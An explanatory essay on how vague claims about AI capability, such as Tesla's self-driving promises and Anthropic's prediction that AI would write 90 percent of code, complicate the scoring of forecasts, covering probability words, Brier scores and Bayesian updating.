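# Vague Claims About AI Capability and Their Effect on AI Risk Forecasts

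## What makes a capability claim vague, and how forecasts are scored

A capability claim is a statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do now, or will be able to do by some date. Companies make such claims when they launch products, and governments make them in speeches and strategies. People who forecast the risks of AI treat them as evidence of how fast the technology is advancing. Many of these claims leave open what would make them true. Suppose a company announces that its system will "do the work of a junior lawyer" by the end of the year. In December the system drafts contracts and researches case law as well as a first-year associate, but a senior lawyer still checks every citation, and the system never meets a client. Two observers could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the claim came true.

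The claim that an AI system will be able to do a junior lawyer's work is vague. Several different outcomes would satisfy it, so people can disagree about whether it came true. Its weak reading is the least demanding thing the words can reasonably mean, which in this case is that the system does most of a junior lawyer's paperwork under supervision. Its strong reading is the most demanding thing they can reasonably mean, perhaps that a law firm could stop hiring junior lawyers. The gap between the weak and strong readings is even wider for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term for broadly human-level AI that has no agreed test.

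Whether a claim is vague is a separate question from whether it is false. In 1965 the polymath Herbert Simon thought that machines were twenty years away from doing "any work a man can do", according to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting*. By 1985 that was wrong on any sensible reading. Uncertainty is also different from vagueness. Someone who gives the system a 30 percent chance of passing July's bar exam is unsure what will happen but clear about what would count as passing. An exact claim can also have a wide range. "The system will draft between 20 and 80 percent of the firm's contracts" commits the company to little, yet anyone with the firm's records could check it.

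The usual remedy is operationalisation, which means replacing a vague term with a test that an outsider could apply. For the lawyer claim, senior lawyers might grade 200 pieces of work without knowing which came from the system and which from first-year associates. AI researchers have some ready-made measures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A forecasting question also needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for settling it, including which version of the system counts, who does the grading, and what happens if nobody runs the test.

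A claim that includes a number can still be hard to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* includes an AI forecaster's assessment of a project to cut common colds by more than half. The United States does not routinely track colds across its population, so even a real success might be hard to demonstrate.

If nobody sets the scoring rules for a forecast in advance, whoever judges it later chooses the test. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, predicted that the iPhone would not get "any significant market share". His prediction often appears on lists of the worst ever made about technology. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a summary of Tetlock and Gardner's argument, gives the iPhone 42 percent of the US smartphone market but only 6 percent of mobile phones worldwide. Ballmer did not specify either market or define "significant".

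### Kent, Tetlock and the words for probability

A forecast can be vague about the event, as Ballmer's was, or about how likely the event is. Research began with vagueness about likelihood, inside American intelligence agencies.

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had approved the sentence. A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This startled the questioner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and discovered that their answers ranged from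 20/80 to 80/20.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that assigned numbers to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6; "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12; and so on down to "almost certainly not" at 7. Analysts were to use "possible", without "serious" or "distinct" in front of it, for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. The chart never became official. Its opponents, whom Kent called "poets", objected that it gave language a bogus precision and that many readers were poets too, who would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. Kent agreed that many readers were like this, and deplored it.

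Later experiments support the poets on that point. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probability the writers could have meant. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range for the phrase. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, where the official range is 5 to 20, the overlap would be 53 percent. When readers saw only the words, the average overlap was 32 percent. Giving them a link to the official table, or a pop-up with the numbers, made no substantial difference. Printing the numbers in brackets beside the phrase raised the overlap to 66 percent.

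Professionals also disagree about what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50 percent or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Official definitions differ too. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 90 percent for the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 percent for the UN's climate panel, and 60 to 90 percent for NATO.

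"Possible" is the most ambiguous of the common probability words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe a synthesis of 20 human studies in which readers split into two groups, one putting "possible" near zero and the other near 50 percent. In the same paper, 19 AI models ranked eleven expressions in the same order as people do, but placed "possible" at about 51 percent on average, against a human mean of about 37 percent. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also found that models often attach more confidence to "possible" than people do. A person who reads "possible" in an AI system's answer may therefore infer a lower probability than the system would have given.

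Tetlock's complaint is about commentators, and it is harsher than Kent's. According to Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, people who read "could" or "might" in isolation take them to mean anything from about 10 to about 85 percent. Tetlock's 2016 slides, *How Much Better Can We Get*, give a narrower range for "might happen", 9 to 64 percent, but "a real possibility" still ranges from 22 to 89 percent. A columnist who warns that a policy could trigger a backlash can therefore defend the warning whether or not the backlash comes. Tetlock thinks high-status pundits have learned this vagueness as a survival skill. Forecasting tournaments prevent it by requiring explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes by fixed dates.

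Vague wording can also hide good judgement. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) covers 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports. The researchers could not code 1,609 of them, about 44 percent, for scoring. The analysts who made the other 2,013 were very good forecasters and, if anything, underconfident. So at least some people who write vaguely have real knowledge, and their readers lose part of it.

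The Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 is the standard example of that loss. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as favourable, as most people might. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop where participants put a number on "fair chance". Their answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60, twice what the Joint Chiefs meant.

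Friedman and colleagues found that numerical forecasts consistently became less accurate when rounded to the categories that analysts' vocabularies allow. They took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and rounded them to two categories to match phrases such as "we assess", three to match levels of confidence, and seven to match the official lists of probability words. Defenders of verbal estimates argue that world politics is too complex for numbers, and that a figure like 60 percent makes a gut feeling look precise. But if the extra detail had been noise, rounding would not have reduced accuracy, and might even have improved it by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

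That is strong evidence for stating probabilities as numbers. It is less relevant to capability claims, because the tournament's questions were about definite events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. "A 70 percent chance of AGI by 2030" includes a number, but it can't be scored until someone defines AGI.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Once the event and the probability are both clear, scoring a forecast is arithmetic. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent probability happen. Each forecast also gets its own Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores (0.7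 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still score poorly. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70 percent chance, and seven happen. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier score is 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. To improve the score, the forecaster has to give higher probabilities to the seven events that happen and lower ones to the three that don't, a skill researchers call discrimination.

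The tournament data come from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers from 2011 to 2015 for a US intelligence research agency. Each year the project named the top 2 percent of its volunteers superforecasters. The term now covers people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The project used Brier's original formula, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That formula adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as large as those above, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5.

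### How a vague claim gets into a forecast

A vague claim can affect a forecast by appearing in the question's wording, by influencing how the question is resolved, or by serving as evidence that changes the forecaster's probability.

Wording matters most when many people answer the same question. If you ask a hundred forecasters for the chance of AGI by 2035, some will picture software that passes most written exams, while others will picture a machine that could run a factory. An aggregate forecast, which combines many people's forecasts into one number (often the median), then mixes answers to different questions. The spread of the forecasts is just as hard to interpret, because two people who give very different probabilities may agree about the technology and disagree only about what "AGI" means.

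The judge's reading of a vague claim can affect the score more than the forecaster's skill does. A forecaster who gave the lawyer claim 70 percent scores 0.09 if the judge adopts the weak reading and 0.49 if the judge adopts the strong one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions about 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split them into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them. Of one group's assessments, 42 percent were true or weakly true, compared with 30 percent of a second group's. Kurzweil himself counted 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147 on another tally. The volunteers marked slightly more than a tenth of the statements impossible to decide, but vagueness does not explain all of the gap between their results and his, since the graders may have had some facts wrong and Kurzweil divided the text into predictions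 differently.

Judges can also reward vagueness without meaning to. In a later round of grading, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told graders to ignore how specific a prediction was. A prediction of a major pandemic in "2018" would count as false or weakly false, while a prediction of one "around 2018" would count as true or weakly true. This is a fair way to measure accuracy, but it rewards forecasters for giving vaguer dates.

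The following example uses invented numbers to show how a vague claim works as evidence. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the lawyer system meets the weak reading and gives the strong reading a 10 percent chance. The company then announces that its system "does the work of a junior lawyer". The probability that it would make this announcement is 0.9 if the strong reading is true and 0.6 if only the weak reading is true, since the words still fit.

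In 1,000 such situations, the strong reading would be true in 100, and the company would make the claim in 90 of those. Only the weak reading would be true in the other 900, and the company would make the claim in 540 of those. The strong reading would therefore be true in 90 of the 630 situations where the company makes the claim, or about 14 percent, so the forecast should rise from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

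Now suppose that independent auditors have tested the system against the strong reading, and that the company can publish an audited claim with probability 0.9 if the strong reading is true but only 0.05 if it is false. The 1,000 situations then produce 90 correct announcements and 45 mistaken ones, so the forecast should rise to 90 out of 135, or about 67 percent. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. For a given starting forecast, the size of the revision depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the vague claim and 18 for the audited one.

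A forecaster can make two opposite mistakes here. One is to treat the vague claim as if auditors had confirmed it and forecast 67 percent when the evidence supports 14. The other is to assume that companies always exaggerate and stay at 10 percent even after the audit, when the evidence supports 67. Either mistake raises the average Brier score above that of the right forecast by the square of the gap between the two probabilities. The increase is about 0.27 for the credulous forecaster and 0.32 for the cynical one, so blanket scepticism is no safer than belief in this example.

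Repetition makes it easy to commit the first error gradually. A forecaster who reads five news stories about the same announcement, and treats each as new evidence with a ratio of 1.5, ends up at 46 percent. The lack of an announcement can also be evidence. A company this ready to make the claim would stay quiet in only 10 of the 100 strong cases but in 360 of the 900 weak ones, so if no announcement comes, the forecast should drop to just under 3 percent.

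In the vague case, the forecast depends most on the 0.6, the chance that the company would use the same words when only the weak reading is true. If that chance were 0.3, the forecast would rise to 25 percent, but at 0.9 it would stay at 10 percent because the announcement would carry no information. Outsiders can estimate this chance only from how a company, or its industry, has used such words before.

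## Driverless vehicles: missed dates and shifting definitions

No industry has described AI capability in vague terms for longer than the driverless vehicle industry. Since 2000, companies and governments have named dates for the arrival of driverless vehicles, and most of those dates have passed. Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, has predicted self-driving Teslas every year since 2013. Some of the industry's claims were precise and turned out to be wrong, while others were so vague that people still disagree about whether they came true.

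### The six levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how much a human still has to do.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times, ready to take over |
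| 3 | Drives in set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic | May look away, but takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and stops safely by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a human could | Nothing |

The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives. A car that can go 500 miles without its driver touching the wheel is still Level 2 if the driver has to watch the road throughout. The "set conditions" at Level 4 can be almost anything. A taxi that works only in a few square miles of Tampa is Level 4, and so is one that works in every American city but not in heavy snow.

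Since 2016, Tesla has sold a Level 2 package under the name "Full Self-Driving", which suggests Level 5, or at least Level 4. In July 2023, when Musk predicted full self-driving by the end of the year, he described it as "maybe what you would call four or five", which leaves open whether the car could drive itself everywhere or only in certain areas. "Driverless" normally means Level 4 or 5, but people also use it for a car with an empty driver's seat and an employee beside it who can press a stop button. "Autonomous" is used even more loosely. Under California's regulations it covers Levels 3 to 5, but advertisers and journalists have also applied it to Level 2. SAE advises against using either "autonomous" or "self-driving".

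A claim that cites an automation level can still be unclear. In 2022 the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood bet $10,000 on whether Level 5 cars would be commercially available in major cities by January 1, 2030. A car that works only in major cities is Level 4, so the two could disagree about who won if a good enough robotaxi service operated in those cities but did not reach Level 5.

### Musk's dates

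| When Musk spoke | Capability promised | Date promised | Outcome by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Teslas drive 90 percent of miles autonomously | 2016 | Missed |
| Oct 2014 | Owner can go to sleep and wake up at the destination | 2023 | Missed |
| Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Jan 2016 | Owner can summon the car from across the country | 2018 | Missed |
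| Oct 2016 | Demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch | End of 2017 | Missed |
| May 2017 | Driver can sleep at the wheel | About 2019 | Missed |
| Mar 2018 | Self-driving covers "all modes of driving" | End of 2019 | Missed |
| Feb 2019 | Car picks up its owner in a parking lot and completes the trip without intervention | End of 2019 | Missed |
| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed; Tesla had none |
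| Jul 2020 | "Basic functionality" for Level 5 | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Jan 2021 | Car drives itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | Missed |
| Aug 2022 | Self-driving in "wide release" in the US | End of 2022 | Depends on the reading |
| Jul 2023 | Full self-driving, Level 4 or 5 | End of 2023 | Missed |
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | Missed |
| Jan 2025 | Unsupervised paid service in Austin | June 2025 | Opened with an employee in the car |
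| Apr 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously | Second half of 2026 | Fewer than 2,000 robotaxis registered in Texas, the main market, in early December |
| Jul 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Jan 2026 | Fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas in early December |

Most of these promises were specific enough to check. Anyone could have checked whether a Tesla drove across the country in 2017 without anyone touching the controls, or counted the robotaxis in 2020. The promises failed under any definition of their terms, because Musk was far too optimistic.

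Whether Tesla kept its 2022 promise does depend on the wording. That November, it opened the test version of its Full Self-Driving software to every North American customer who had paid for it. Self-driving was therefore in wide release if the term meant that product, but not if it meant cars that drive themselves. The Austin service raises a similar problem with the word "unsupervised". It opened on June 22, 2025, within the promised month and with nobody in the driver's seat, but an employee sat in the front passenger seat with access to an emergency stop. The service was unsupervised only if that employee doesn't count as a supervisor.

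Musk often added that regulators might cause delay. This caveat makes a forecast harder to score, because the forecast can fail even if the speaker was right about the technology. But regulators cannot explain most of the misses, since Waymo, the driverless-car company that began as a Google project, had a California permit to test without safety drivers from October 2018.

Musk has also met some of his target dates. In June 2025, the month he had predicted, a Tesla drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer. Production of the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, began on schedule in April 2026, though very slowly. Both were single events, predicted weeks or months ahead and largely under Tesla's control.

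Musk's missed dates, more than a dozen of them, mostly reflect one repeated error about how hard driving is, rather than independent failures. His estimate of the time remaining fell from three years in 2013 to two in 2015, and from 2019 he usually promised to reach the goal by the end of the current year or the next. Someone who had adjusted for earlier misses would have lengthened the estimate.

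Few of the statements can be given a Brier score, because "confident" and "I think" don't correspond to agreed probabilities. But in February 2019, Musk said he was certain. If that means a probability of 100 percent, his forecast scores 1, the worst possible.

### Other companies' dates

Like Musk, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin was optimistic. In September 2012 he said that you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars. Five years later, members of the public around Phoenix were riding in Waymo's cars with an employee at the wheel. Waymo opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the general public in October 2020. Brin's forecast was on time if the rides with an employee count, and about three years late if they don't.

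Carmakers often made more exact predictions, but these turned out to be less accurate. Nissan promised in 2013 to sell several autonomous models by 2020, but in 2020 its cars still needed a driver watching the road. In August 2016 Ford made an unusually clear promise to put a high-volume Level 4 car, with no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial ride-hailing by 2021. Ford never launched the car, and Argo AI, the company developing its driving system, shut down in 2022. Also in 2016, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, but they provided almost none.

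General Motors planned in 2017 to launch driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, three years late and on a small scale. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's driverless permits, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

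In 2018, Waymo announced orders for up to 20,000 Jaguars and plans for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Readers could easily have pictured a fleet of 82,000, but "up to" committed Waymo to no minimum. The 3,871 robotaxis it had in service in June 2026 therefore did not contradict the announcement.

### Two government targets

In 2000, the US Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001 to set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The wording was broad enough to include remote-controlled vehicles, so a vehicle did not have to make any decisions for itself.

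In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert by itself, and the best entry covered just over seven. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. By 2015 the US Army had bought thousands of small robots, mostly for bomb disposal, but had no unmanned combat vehicles in regular service. An official who cited the bomb-disposal robots as success would have been easy to refute, because the goal specified combat vehicles, the fraction that had to be unmanned, and the year.

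The British government's targets were easier to reinterpret. In November 2017 the chancellor, Philip Hammond, set a target of having fully driverless cars, with no safety attendant on board, on the roads by 2021. In early 2019 the Department for Transport said it was on track. Then in April 2021 it announced that the first self-driving cars could be on British roads by the end of the year, but it now meant cars with automated lane keeping, which could stay in a single motorway lane at up to 37 miles per hour with a driver ready to take over on request. The department had kept the year and the word "self-driving" but lowered the standard from Level 4 to Level 3. Thatcham Research, which British insurers fund, objected that such cars were not self-driving.

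The government also missed the weaker target. In August 2022 ministers promised a wider rollout of self-driving vehicles by 2025. When Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, they were speaking of 2026 instead. In June 2025 a new government planned small commercial pilots without safety drivers from spring 2026, with the full Act to take effect in the second half of 2027. At the end of 2025, four years after Hammond's deadline, British drivers still could not buy a car that they could legally stop monitoring while it drove itself.

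### Puffery and product names

Tesla has had to defend its self-driving claims against investors and against California's vehicle regulator. It beat the investors and lost to the regulator.

American investors can sue over misleading statements that matter to a reasonable investor, but not over "puffery", meaning praise or optimism too vague for such an investor to rely on. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit over what Musk and Tesla had told investors about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. The disputed promises included an assurance that drivers could "go to sleep" in their cars by 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (2024). In passages quoted in Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense*, the judge found that statements that the technology would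 arrive "aspirationally by the end of the year" were too vague to rely on, and that nobody could objectively verify descriptions such as "superhuman" and "absurdly safe".

In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal without relying on puffery, which complicates the idea that the doctrine gives companies a strong legal reason to be vague. They held that at least four of the eight statements about timelines were opinions, and that the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved them. They also held that his phrase "capable of zero intervention drives" did not mean the car was already fully autonomous, because he had also mentioned having to intervene. Tesla's repeated warnings that progress might be slower than planned weakened the case that it meant to deceive anyone. The decision sets no precedent,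 and the court refused a rehearing in January 2026, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

The law also protects exact forward-looking statements if meaningful warnings accompany them. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* describes a 2021 ruling on Tesla's goal of building 5,000 cars a week, a target anyone could check. An executive can therefore avoid trouble with investors by being vague, presenting a claim as an honest opinion, or attaching warnings to a precise claim. Vagueness is the easiest option, since it requires no warnings and leaves no clear miss to report.

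Product names get less protection. In 2021, Tesla advertised a $10,000 "Full Self-Driving" option and told buyers on the same website that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous (Fortune, 2021). The law professor Bryant Walker Smith asked how a driver can "use a full self-driving system" (The Washington Times, 2022). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) formally accused Tesla of false advertising. Tesla replied that the department had known about the names for years and that the case violated the company's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

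In November 2025, an administrative judge ruled against Tesla over the names "Full Self-Driving" and "Autopilot". Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the ruling that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false". The judge did not find the same of "Autopilot", which Tesla had long compared to aircraft systems that still need a pilot. The judge still ruled that name unlawful, finding that Tesla had deliberately used its ambiguity to mislead buyers while "maintaining some level of deniability about the intended meaning". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, which is similar to the argument that had worked against the investors.

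The penalty was mild. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot". Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla then dropped "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing and kept both licences.

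Customers may still win more from Tesla, because in August 2025 a federal judge allowed some buyers to sue as a group. According to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), part of the judge's reasoning was that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the package would have read Tesla's own description of it. So far, though, the California ruling has only led Tesla to change its wording, nine years after it began selling "Full Self-Driving". That would do little to deter a company from choosing an ambiguous name.

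### Driverless services in late 2026

| Service | Where it operates | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 US cities | Nobody in the car; remote staff can advise it |
| Tesla Robotaxi | Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa | Nobody in the car |
| Tesla Robotaxi | San Francisco Bay Area | Safety driver in every car |
| Zoox, owned by Amazon | Las Vegas, with paid rides since August 2026 | Nobody in the car |
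| Apollo Go, owned by Baidu | More than ten Chinese cities | No staff on board in most of Wuhan since 2024; varies elsewhere |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Customers' own cars, in the US and some other countries | The driver, at all times |

Waymo is well ahead in the United States, with more than 500,000 paid rides a week. In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities by the count in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But in November California barred driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide.

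Tesla carried its first passengers without an employee on board in January 2026. The change was gradual. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without employees on board. The service has grown quickly since, and on November 10 Tesla passed Waymo in vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, by 1,302 to 1,297.

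These counts need careful interpretation. A registered vehicle has permission to operate, but it may be parked. A "city" can mean a service area of 24 square miles, as with Tesla in Tampa, or 690, as with Tesla in Austin. Mileage totals are also ambiguous. On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether this included supervised rides or testing before the paid service began.

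It is unclear from the figures which reading is correct. Tesla reported 3.3 million unsupervised miles in October. To reach 10 million about six weeks later, its fleet would have had to drive about 160,000 miles a day, or roughly 120 miles for each of the 1,300 vehicles Kothari says it has. A busy taxi can drive that far in a day, but the fleet was smaller for much of the period. Waymo had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August, so it is ahead of Tesla on either reading.

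The promise of a taxi with nobody in it has therefore been kept, but late. Tesla promised it for 2020 and delivered it in 2026. Several other promises remain unmet. No company has a Level 5 car, and no Tesla owner can legally sleep on the way to work, which Musk first said would be possible by 2023. Owners also cannot yet send their cars out to earn money as robotaxis. Musk was confident in July 2025 that this would happen in 2026, but in October 2026 Tesla moved the date to 2027. Tesla has also said private buyers may receive a Cybercab by the end of this year, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they would have no way to use it.

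### Forecasts from outside the industry

In early 2018, two writers who were not selling robotaxis made forecasts that anyone can now check. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave probabilities for February 2023. He gave an 80 percent chance that an average person could hail a self-driving car in at least one US city, and a 30 percent chance that they could do so in at least five of the ten largest. He gave a 10 percent chance that self-driving trucks would have replaced at least 5 percent of American truck drivers, and a 30 percent chance that an average person could buy a self-driving car for under $100,000.

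The first event happened, in Phoenix. If the other three did not, the average Brier score is about 0.06, which is very good, although four related questions are a small sample. The score also depends on what counts as a self-driving car. A judge who accepted Tesla's product name at face value would rule that people could buy one for under $100,000, and the average would rise to about 0.16.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a critic of the industry's hype, erred in the opposite direction from Musk. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service before 2032 that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off, even within a restricted area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Its cars can still request advice from remote staff, so a strict judge might not count it as driverless. By the ordinary meaning of the word, Brooks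 was at least seven years too pessimistic.

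## Anthropic's predictions: 90 percent of code, and "powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That month Anthropic also announced that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and sent the US government a submission on the subject. The coding deadline passed in September 2025, but the deadline for "powerful AI" is still a few months away, so that forecast could still come true.

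### Ninety percent of which code?

Amodei made the code prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. Programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions. Amodei gave a specific percentage and timeframe, but he did not say whose code he meant or which lines would count.

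On the strong reading, he meant all the code that professional programmers produce anywhere. AI was not writing 90 percent of that code by September 2025. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put the share at his company at about 30 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Nolan also cites a study published in *Science* in January 2026, estimating that AI had written about 29 percent of American programmers' Python functions on GitHub.

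On the weak reading, Amodei meant only Anthropic's own code, and his account of how much Claude wrote varied. In September 2025 he said it was "70, 80, 90%". In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on "many teams" but "not uniformly". News articles reported that the prediction was "absolutely true" but left out this qualification.

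Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the claim that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code, meaning code added to the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. The company-wide share was closer to 90 percent than to 50 only if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts. Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders could not check his estimates.

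AI's share of a company's code can depend heavily on which code is counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's engineers merge 100,000 lines in a month, of which AI wrote 50,000. They also run 400,000 lines of throwaway scripts, of which AI wrote 392,000. An executive could honestly say that AI wrote 50 percent of the code, counting only merged lines, or 88 percent, counting all the code (442,000 of 500,000 lines).

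Greenblatt thought most people would take the prediction to be about merged code, and concluded that it had failed. To score it, he treated "three to six months" as a probability of about 65 percent that it would come true within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, where lower is better and a 50 percent forecast would have scored 0.25. Greenblatt had expected the prediction to fail, and guessed that his own forecast would have scored a little over one "bit" better than Amodei's. A forecaster scores one bit better than another by giving the actual outcome twice the probability. On this interpretation Amodei gave failure a 35 percent chance, so Greenblatt would have needed to give it a little over 70 percent. His estimate of the difference is rough because he had not published a probability in advance.

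### The figures for 2026

Greenblatt urged Anthropic to publish its figure in a formal document that explained what the figure included. In January 2026 the company's figures were still informal and inconsistent. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote that AI now produced all of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a company-wide figure of 70 to 90 percent.

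In June, Anthropic published a defined figure in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Favaro and Clark explain in a footnote that Anthropic's leaders had been estimating 90 percent or more because they included scripts and experimental code. Favaro and Clark also think the 80 percent figure is conservative, because Anthropic's attribution system misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and the lines it does not attribute to Claude include automatically generated code that no human typed.

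Some headlines used the higher number. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* put the leaders' estimate in the headline and the measured share in the text, while Fortune (2026) reported "more than 80%". Both are accurate. But because the "90 percent" headlines of October 2025 had overstated the share, someone who remembered them would have thought that nothing had changed in eight months, when the share of merged code had probably risen from about half to more than four fifths.

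Anthropic gave a still higher figure in the prospectus for its stock market listing. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The wording changed again in the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which refers to Claude's code. That could mean the code for one product rather than the whole company's.

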